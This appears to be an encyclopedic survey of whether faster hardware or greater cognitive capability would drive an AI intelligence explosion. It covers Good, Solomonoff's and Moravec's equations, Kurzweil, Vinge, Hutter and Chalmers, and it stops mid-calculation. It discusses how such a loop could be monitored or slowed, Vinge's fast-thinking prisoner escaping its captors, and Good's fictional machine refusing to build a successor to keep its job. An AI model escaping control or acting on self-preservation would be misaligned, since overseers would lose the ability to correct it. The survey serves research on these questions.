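# Whether hardware speed or cognitive capability drives an intelligence explosion

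## What an intelligence explosion is and what could drive it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the standard argument for it in the 1960s. It remained speculative for decades because no machine could do a noticeable share of AI research, but that has changed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to fully automate their research and development (R&D).

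Researchers who consider an intelligence explosion a serious possibility disagree about what would drive it. Some point to faster computers, some to better thinking, and some to what a system knows and is allowed to do.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

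The argument also requires the process to repeat, a step Good left implicit. Ord (2026) describes this repetition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the one before at intellectual work, including building AI. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement. He uses the term broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon peter out.

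A feedback loop becomes an explosion only if each round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker, over many rounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the difference with the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library and helped Xerox's own staff work a little faster. The copier therefore technically started a feedback loop in photocopier research, but the loop died out almost instantly.

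Chan and colleagues have in mind an intelligence explosion that compresses years of advances into months or less. Others have meant something far more abrupt, such as the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, which would take minutes, hours or days. Luuk (2026) argues against Bostrom's version in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, but one can reject it and still expect the slower one. Some of the disagreement in this debate comes from people arguing about different speeds.

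Good did not say what would improve from one machine to the next. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined that engineers would start with a machine as bright as a small lizard, work up to one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and then, for a small further cost, reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". That phrase combines two different improvements, since a more economical machine gets more thinking out of the same resources and a larger one has more resources.

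Good's 1965 paper again does not separate hardware from cognitive capability. Good considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely average artificial mind would be a poor bargain, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost.

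Good's argument depends heavily on this last claim, but he gave little support for it. The claim assumes that more equipment produces better thinking, and that the improvement is large relative to the equipment added. Much of the current disagreement is about whether this is true.

### Four things that can grow

A team of ten people with a fixed salary budget, who look for better ways to train AI models, could improve in four ways.

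The members of a research team could become faster. If they all thought and typed ten times as quickly, they would get through a year of thinking in about five weeks. They would reach the same conclusions sooner, and they would also fail sooner at any problem they could not have solved in a whole career at their old speed. An experiment that needs three weeks on the laboratory's computers would still take three weeks, which would feel like thirty to the team.

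AI systems could become more numerous. A hundred people of the same ability can follow more leads at once than ten can, though some will duplicate each other's work, and extra people help little where each step depends on the one before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers a society of software minds that spends all its extra computing power on adding members, without making any member more intelligent. The society may invent more per year, and one might regard it as a single, cleverer organism. But Hutter sees no guarantee that it would be more intelligent as a whole, because there is no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result. The line between a group and a single mind is also less sharp for machines than for people. Good noted in 1962 that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a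 matter of definition whether they were one machine or several.

Suppose a laboratory's ten researchers did the same work for a tenth of the pay. Their research would not change at first, but the laboratory could use the savings to hire ninety more people at the new rate. The equivalent for an AI system is greater efficiency, meaning that it does more useful work per unit of computing power ("compute") on tasks it can already do. Efficiency matters to the loop mostly because the compute it frees can be used for additional work.

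Finally, they could become more capable, meaning that they could solve problems the old team would never have solved at any speed or in any number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model of research does not account for this. The model measures research effort in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Taken literally, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, but it is much less clear at what point numbers can no longer replace ability.

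"Explosion" can refer to runaway growth in any of the four. A speed explosion is a runaway increase in how fast minds run, with no change in what they can work out given enough time. Ord calls runaway growth in efficiency alone an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", because it multiplies the supply of AI workers without making any of them cleverer. Good's definition describes a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it seems to require growth in capability.

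### Hardware and software

A second distinction is between improvements in hardware and improvements in software. Chan and colleagues define hardware advances as anything that raises the quality or quantity of the computing equipment developers use to build and run AI. Software advances improve the data, algorithms, code and working processes of AI research. They include more efficient training, better practice material for models, and better management of the research.

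The two kinds of advance feed back at very different rates. When a company finds a better training method, it can use the improved system for the next round of research almost immediately. A better chip design has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that typically last years. Much recent work therefore focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. Hardware progress can mean either better chips or more chips. Hutter describes this as the difference between an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and an "outward" one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency.

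Better hardware can make AI researchers more intelligent as well as faster, so the distinction between hardware and software is not the same as the distinction between speed and intelligence. Suppose a company replaces all its chips with ones that do twice as many operations per second for the same price and electricity. It could run each of its AI researchers faster, run twice as many at the same speed, or let each one reason for twice as many steps before it answers, which often yields a better answer. It could also use the new chips to train a larger model that can do things the old one could not. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a developer can use any increase in the compute available for running models to run more AI researchers, to let each one reason for longer, or to do some of both. They expect developers to put the gains wherever they are most productive.

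Software works the same way. A training method that needs half the compute lets a company train an equally capable model at half the cost, or a more capable one at the original cost. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "software progress" hard to measure, since nobody yet knows how a single number should weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability.

"Hardware speed" can mean the speed of a single component or the total amount of computation a machine can do, and a chip can improve much more in one than in the other. I. J. Good expected computer components to become about a million times faster than the brain's, but he did not conclude that a computer would think a million times faster. The brain has billions of neurons working at the same time, and he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He was not sure, because neurons are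 unreliable and a machine with dependable parts might need fewer operations.

### Three uses of compute

AI research uses compute in three ways. Training compute creates a model. Experimental compute tests ideas, such as new training methods, often on small models first. Inference compute runs the finished models, including any that work as researchers. For the team of ten, these correspond roughly to their schooling, their laboratory and their working hours.

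A claim that compute will, or will not, hold back an intelligence explosion means little unless it specifies what the compute is used for. Suppose a software advance halves the inference compute that each AI researcher needs. A company can now run twice as many researchers, but it has no more compute for their experiments. Unless it moves chips from one use to the other, or finds a way to run experiments with less compute, its workforce doubles while the number of experiments stays the same.

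Authors also differ in what they count as compute. Tadepalli counts only inference compute, and he says his model does not cover how a shortage of training or experimental compute could prevent an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the models that companies run internally for experiments when they estimate how fast inference compute is growing. Two estimates of "compute growth" may therefore measure different things.

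A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between training the next model, testing ideas, and running the models that generate them. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to find out how companies divide their research spending between human staff, experiments, and running AI researchers, because estimates of the loop's strength depend on that division.

### The main answers, and why the choice matters

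The oldest proposed driver of an intelligence explosion is hardware speed. Ord traces the idea to a small group of computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, who modelled AI workers that speed up the improvement of computer chips. If the AI workers run on the chips they improve, each gain in speed shortens the wait for the next, and this feedback can produce an explosion even if the workers become no cleverer.

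A rival view is that cognitive capability drives an intelligence explosion. On this view, a faster mind only reaches the same conclusions sooner, and an explosion in Good's sense needs systems that can do intellectual work their predecessors could not. Such systems might also find better methods without more chips.

Luuk instead argues that intelligence has little effect without knowledge and control, where control means the set of actions a system is able and permitted to take. A dull system with decisive access can change the world far more than a brilliant one that cannot act or communicate. This account is more about a system's effect on the world than about how AI research accelerates, but it also applies to research when the next improvement depends on a test that someone has to authorise and carry out.

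Tadepalli argues that an explosion needs both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the research tasks that AI cannot do eventually limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of inference compute must be divided among more and more tasks.

Whether hardware or software drives an intelligence explosion affects how it could be monitored and slowed. Benthall (2017) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if data and hardware limit the growth of intelligence, regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than algorithm designers. Growth driven by hardware would also give some warning, because factories and data centres take years to build. A software-driven loop could speed up inside existing data centres, and a count of new chips would miss it. More useful measures would be the share of research that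 AI systems do and the pace of algorithmic progress, but Chan and colleagues note that much of this information exists only inside the companies. Slowing such a loop would mean limiting how companies use their automated researchers, or how much capabilities may rise within a given period.

If Luuk is right, the most effective ways to slow an intelligence explosion are narrower permissions and tighter secrecy, which apply to systems at any level of ability. If efficiency and capability are both necessary, a lasting slowdown in either would prevent a software-driven explosion, so a forecaster would have to watch whichever was improving more slowly.

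## The case for hardware speed

Human engineers have made computers faster at a fairly steady pace for decades. Moore's law, the best-known description of that pace, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. These doublings did not make the engineers think any faster. On the hardware view, once AI systems design the chips they run on, each doubling in chip speed also doubles the speed of the designers.

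### Solomonoff's model

Ord gives the simplest version of the loop. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of chips. Once they run on the new chips, they can do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter. The tenth would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. The total time in years, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches 4 but never exceeds it, so the chips would be infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year. The researchers would not notice the acceleration, because each doubling would still feel like two years to them.

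Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled AI researchers that become more numerous rather than faster, because a dollar buys more computing power over time. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size.

Let c be the size of that community, human and artificial together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The model has two equations:

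dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The top equation means that the community grows by whatever computing power the money buys. The bottom one means that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which gives a halving of cost every four years when c stays at 1. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, c is 2 and the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives:

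dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth now depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date for any positive level of spending. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, this takes a little under five years. It takes about eleven years with a tenth of that spending and between 21 and 22 with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices offset most of the cut.

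Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then, and about 100 million after forty years of falling prices. From that point, spending ten million dollars a year would lead to the infinity in about eleven years.

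He predicted growth of at least a hundredfold rather than an actual infinity, noting that infinities in scientific equations usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

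The model also applies only once people have built a machine that solves problems about as well as a human. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck to building one was a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to fifty years. So even in the founding model of the hardware view, hardware drives the explosion only after a theoretical breakthrough has made it possible.

### How fast the chips must improve

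The four-year series requires every round of research to double the speed of chips. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how far one can weaken that requirement. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. If every new piece of knowledge also multiplies speed by some factor, speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec called this second assumption "surely too optimistic" because a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete or dilutes its effect.

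He then tried weaker assumptions. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. The square is not an outlandish assumption, since it holds if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 is enough, although the infinity comes later as the exponent approaches 1.

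The same result is easier to see with generations of chips. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of thinking to design, and the first takes two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, two thirds of a year, half a year and so on. The total has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, reaching a little over ten years after a hundred generations. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, half a year, two ninths of a year and so on, and the total never exceeds 3.3 years. According to Ord, who has since proved a general theorem about the length of improvement rounds, the speed-up needed to keep the total finite is only slightly above n. The total still grows without limit if the speed-up is n log n, but stays finite if it is n(log n)².

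A slowdown in Moore's law alone would therefore not refute the hardware view. Even if chips improved far more slowly than exponentially from one generation to the next, the series would still have a finite sum, provided that only thinking takes time.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered an answer to Solomonoff's worry about undiscovered technologies. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolutionary processes, in which he included technology, speed up because people or organisms use the methods from one stage to create the next. A successful process also attracts more resources. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelling off. Kurzweil claimed that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so the overall trend continues.

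His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in this sequence, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected them to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. Four successful transitions are an impressive record but do not guarantee a fifth, so his answer to Solomonoff still relies partly on past performance.

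Kurzweil's equations also imply less explosive growth than his prose describes. In them, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives only steady exponential growth, as in Moravec's similar case. To get acceleration, Kurzweil added the assumption that spending on computers also grows exponentially. This produces a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If spending stopped growing, progress in the model would return to an ordinary exponential.

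*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, acknowledges that slightly different equations would make knowledge infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil doubted this was possible with finite matter and energy, and he thought a double exponential fitted the data. He used "the Singularity" to mean a period when change is too rapid for people to follow but growth rates remain finite.

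Kurzweil forecast that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049. He estimated that one brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected computing power to grow so fast that an error of a factor of ten or more in this estimate would shift the dates by only a few years. But he described this hardware as "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He hoped to get the software by scanning a human brain in detail and copying its design.

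### From cheap hardware to human-level AI

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, describes a "hardware argument" that he attributes to Solomonoff, Moravec and others. In this argument, Moore's law will deliver cheap processors as powerful as the human brain by, for example, 2040. Researchers will develop human-level AI within thirty years of that date, and this will lead to an intelligence explosion by 2070. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, give a version in which researchers develop the software within two decades and human-level AI arrives before 2060.

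Sandberg found the forecast about processors fairly plausible. He also thought it moderately plausible that human-level AI would lead to an explosion, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution did not optimise humans for AI research. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to human-level AI, because people can own a powerful computer without knowing what program to run on it.

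He and Carl Shulman found that better hardware had improved AI in some areas, such as chess and computer vision, but that better software had often produced larger gains. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They suspected that AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another. On such a problem, ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

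That evidence is old, and hardware has turned out to matter more than it suggested. Developers have since found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Researchers still need a suitable training method, but once they have one, more hardware improves the result fairly predictably.

Shulman and Sandberg also consider what happens if the critics are right that software is the obstacle, and it takes decades longer than hardware. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so by the time somebody wrote the software, the available hardware would far exceed what one human-level AI needs. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already thought it likely that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware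 had substantially overtaken the brain, because the software would take many false starts.

Suppose, for example, that a project has a budget of one billion dollars, just enough to run one human-level AI when the necessary chips first become available. If the software is ready then, the project can run only one AI until it gets more or better chips. If the software arrives twenty years later and the price of computing has halved every two years, the same budget can run about a thousand immediately.

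Someone who is optimistic about software should therefore expect an early explosion that at first grows only about as fast as hardware improves, while a pessimist should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth. This is a problem for critics who reject the hardware argument in order to dismiss the danger, because most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after decades of disappointment and would have little time to make the systems safe.

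The conclusion depends on the breakthrough being sudden. If software improves gradually and AI systems take over research tasks one by one, companies use the spare chips along the way and a smaller overhang remains. But modern AI creates some overhang even when hardware is scarce, because training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A company that has used all its chips for training can then run a great many copies on the same chips.

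### Benthall's argument about prediction

Benthall, in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, came to favour hardware over algorithms while arguing that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He treated prediction as an essential part of intelligence, and modelled a system that predicts by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data. Such a system could improve itself in four ways:

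- It could calculate more accurately, but it cannot do better than a perfectly accurate calculation.
- It could calculate faster, up to the maximum speed of its hardware.
- It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them except by learning from data.
- It could obtain better data, for which Benthall found no upper limit, but it has to interact with the world to collect them.

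He concluded that a self-improving predictor would "need foremost to acquire faster hardware and better data". The system cannot get either just by rewriting its own code. If both become harder to get as the system becomes more intelligent, progress may never accelerate. In one of his examples, intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty of improvement stays constant, but its growth approaches linear if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence.

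The weakness of this argument is that a limit matters only when a system is near it. Benthall showed that algorithms can improve only up to a limit, but he did not show that existing algorithms are close to it. A system that gets a thousandth of the possible performance out of its chips could improve a great deal before it needed new ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues, in reply to sceptics who focus on hardware, that a software-driven explosion would not have to wait for new chips.

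Software has improved enormously, but the gains have depended partly on hardware. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that better algorithms have raised efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers who kept training at the largest scales. Developers of small models gained far less over the same period, because the most important advances help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress by making such advances harder to use and to discover.

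*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this dependence with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability in proportion to their quality, but only up to the level that the available training compute can support. Further algorithmic progress then has no effect until the developer gets more compute. If AI worked this way, a software-driven explosion on a fixed stock of chips would stall.

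The same paper warns against reading too much into the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Past data cannot settle this, because compute grew throughout the period in which Gundlach and colleagues measured progress.

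Data is also less of a separate obstacle in AI research than Benthall suggested, because researchers generate much of the data they need by training models and observing how well they work. They can do this inside the data centre, but it takes compute, which gives hardware a larger role.

### Factories, research effort and physical limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a version of the four-year series to an internet mailing list in 1996. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years, so with AI researchers it would double every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. In a two-line reply, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a constant doubling time in subjective years.

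Yudkowsky soon conceded much of this, writing in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) that the scenario was not a plausible forecast, partly because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever. He had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and as a pessimistic case that left out any increase in intelligence.

One reason to doubt a constant doubling time is that chip research has become harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a rough calculation that spreads this rise evenly over some twenty doublings, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If the researchers also become twice as fast each time, their speed grows much faster than the work,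 and the series adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4.

Manufacturing is a more serious problem, because faster thinking does not make a factory run proportionally faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes one year of research and one year of chip production. If research time halves with each doubling but production still takes a year, ten doublings take about twelve years, compared with about four if production time also halved. The pace settles at one doubling a year, which is very fast by historical standards but is steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. AI systems might also shorten production, but for an unlimited number of doublings to fit into a finite time, production time would have to keep shrinking towards zero, including the time that physical and chemical processes take.

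Ord also notes that Moore's law has required increasing amounts of money. Solomonoff's equations include the cost of buying computers, but not the cost of building ever more expensive chip factories. In his model, artificial scientists reduce the price of computing by thinking alone. In practice, their owner would have to earn or borrow the money for each new factory, which adds delays that faster chips do not shorten.

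Physical limits would end the series even if money and factories were no obstacle. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that processors built with CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, could eventually do about 200 times as many operations per joule as those available at the time. They aimed for accuracy only within a factor of ten. A 200-fold gain is fewer than eight doublings. A different technology might go further, as Kurzweil expected, but developers would have to invent it and build an industry around it.

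These limits rule out the infinity but leave room for large gains. Chips 200 times as efficient could run about 200 times as many AI researchers of a given design on the same electricity. Some of the gain might instead make each researcher faster. Salamon (2011) points out that software minds can move to faster hardware when it becomes available, whereas a biological brain runs at a fixed rate. Hardware therefore determines how many AI researchers can run, and how fast, even if better hardware cannot sustain an explosion by itself.

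The number of researchers matters less when they cannot divide the work effectively. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort is limited either by researchers and other raw inputs or by the means of coordinating them, whichever is scarcer. A company with a million AI researchers but tools for organising only ten thousand would waste most of its workforce. Faster researchers avoid much of this problem because they can do the steps of a project in order without splitting it up. Solomonoff thought that one large machine would avoid it too, because its parts could exchange ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into speech. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be far more than n times as productive. If he was right, more hardware could improve the quality of thinking as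 well as increase the quantity, but his equations did not include this effect, and they do not answer Hanson's objection that computer power is not the same as smartness.

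## The case for cognitive capability

The view that cognitive capability drives an intelligence explosion starts from Hanson's objection that computer power is not the same as smartness. The difficulty is that extra time often improves an answer, so it is hard to separate thinking faster from thinking better.

### Speed from inside and outside

In Hutter's thought experiment, software minds live in a virtual world on a computer that gets faster. He called these minds "insiders" and used "outsiders" for the ordinary humans who watch without speeding up.

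Suppose the computer runs the whole virtual world, both the minds and their surroundings, a thousand times faster. The insiders notice no change within their world, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts all speed up by the same factor. A problem that used to take them a month still takes a month by their own calendar. If they can observe the real world, they see it slow down, and the people there seem slower but no less clever. If the speed-up follows a runaway course like the four-year series, an endless future for the insiders fits into a finite time outside.

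The outsiders see inventions appear faster and faster until they can no longer follow. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion. Hutter noted that if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence, the outsiders might understand the replay, because the insiders could differ from them only in speed and information. He thought it unlikely that humans are that close to the limit. But nothing in the example makes the insiders more intelligent, so a speed explosion does not by itself produce an intelligence explosion.

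Speeding up only the minds, and not the world around them, makes a difference. AI researchers would be closer to this situation, since factories and telescopes would not speed up with them. Hutter expected a faster agent to make better decisions because it has more time to think between observations. A chess player who thinks ten times as fast has, in effect, ten times as long for each move. But the agent also gets less new information per hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspected that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

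Hutter then asked whether one program is more intelligent than another if both give the same output for every input but the first takes half as long. He left the question open, but his reasoning suggests that it is not. If faster hardware does not make a mind more intelligent, a faster way of computing the same answers should not either. In Tadepalli's terms, the faster program is more efficient but no more capable.

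Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even if algorithms improved, so he was not arguing that algorithms matter more than hardware. He gave little argument for doubting this scenario, which is the one that much recent work takes most seriously.

### The fast-thinking dog

The best-known argument against speed comes from Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the captors gives the prisoner almost two years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually get out. He called a mind with human ability but much greater speed "weakly superhuman".

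Vinge argued that strong superhumanity would take more than extra speed. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because lack of time is not what keeps a dog from learning algebra. Hutter similarly observed that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster.

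In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued against people who expect Moore's law to produce runaway intelligence. A dog that thinks faster, he wrote, is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh, a computer scientist, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their progress would run away. He pointed out that human intelligence takes years of experience and training, and he was not convinced that a higher clock speed could shorten them. This part of his argument is much weaker now, because developers use fast hardware to train a model in months on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

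Walsh put more weight on a different argument, which is also a problem for the capability view. A system can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but they still relied on people to improve the method that trained them. The objection is weaker when the task is writing code for AI research, as it now often is.

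The dog argument assumes that the mind stays the same while its speed changes. Vinge added in passing that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before being run at high speed. The argument also concerns a mind that cannot do research at all, whereas humans have achieved a great deal in a thousand years with brains that changed very little.

### Returns on speed and on brain size

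Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because there has been time for discoveries to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity, and more inventors would not have removed the need to wait.

Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence than a brain can in the same time. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps, although billions of neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. That is about a hundred times the number of remarks in a conversation lasting 150,000 years without a break.

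Faster thinking speeds up research more in some fields than in others. In pure mathematics, thinking is nearly the only thing that takes time. Particle physicists and astronomers spend much of their time waiting for instruments, and Yudkowsky remarked that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he noted that most laboratories close at night, and inferred that thought limits most research more than equipment does. By that test, an AI laboratory whose computers run experiments around the clock is more like an observatory, where equipment is the main limit.

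By this time Yudkowsky no longer thought returns on hardware speed were very likely to be a key ongoing factor. He expected larger gains from better algorithms, and he thought an AI system would spread onto existing computers instead of waiting for a new generation of chips. He also noted that processors had hardly become faster at sequential work since 2004. He still thought that very fast thinking would arrive at some stage, possibly because better algorithms would need fewer steps for each thought.

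Yudkowsky's evidence for the importance of algorithms came partly from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought that most of the difference in ability must come from how the brain works. Natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. The mathematician John von Neumann was also far more productive than an average scientist, though his brain was not even twice as large.

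Yudkowsky still thought brain size mattered. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a slightly smaller brain do the same thinking, and additional thinking brought little advantage, natural selection should favour the smaller brain because it uses less energy. Over most of hominid evolution brains grew instead, so better mental "algorithms" must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This is evidence against any theory on which each equal step in intelligence needs several times as much hardware as the last. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, it does not show how much a larger brain would gain if its algorithms stayed the same. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so larger may not always have been better.

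A larger brain has more hardware without being faster, and so does a larger AI model. The scaling laws suggest that size has done more for AI than Yudkowsky expected when he wrote that software usually contributes more than hardware. He did allow that more hardware could make better algorithms more valuable, and vice versa. He even thought that running an existing design on vastly more computing power might be enough to start an intelligence explosion. The capability view therefore allows hardware a large role, as long as the hardware changes what the system can do.

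### Speed and intelligence growing together

In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) assumed that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. Either a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion could therefore happen without the other, but Chalmers thought the two would work particularly well together.

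Suppose a machine can build a successor in two years of its own time, that the successor is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and that each successor can do the same. The tenth successor arrives in just under four years and is about a thousand times as fast as the first machine and 2.6 times as intelligent. If speed stayed constant and every round took two years, the tenth successor would be just as intelligent but would take 20 years to arrive. In this example, speed determines when the successors arrive, but their intelligence depends on the gain in each round.

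The example depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains were instead 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, total intelligence would never rise by more than about 21 per cent, even if the machines doubled in speed every round and so completed an unlimited number of rounds in four years.

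"Ten per cent more intelligent" also has no agreed meaning, and Chalmers acknowledged that his argument might succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. He therefore restated it without the concept of intelligence. The new version requires only an ability that helps a person or machine build systems with more of that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities would grow explosively only if they improved along with programming, or whichever ability drives the process. Skill at science might, but Chalmers was less sure that the capacity for happiness would.

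Chalmers applied the distinction to brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain in software, which Kurzweil hoped would produce human-level AI. Once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent, so emulation alone would not clearly lead beyond human intelligence. But Chalmers thought that fast or numerous emulations might find another method much sooner than humans would. Speed could therefore hasten a gain in capability, even though it is not itself such a gain.

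### When time can buy quality

The best reply to the dog argument is that more time can produce better answers when answers are easier to check than to find. A fast system can generate many candidates, test them, and keep one that passes. Someone who sees only the final answer may be unable to tell whether the system is fast or clever.

Suppose system A solves a certain problem with a probability of 5 per cent on each try. The tries are independent, and a reliable test recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in n tries is:

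1 − 0.95ⁿ

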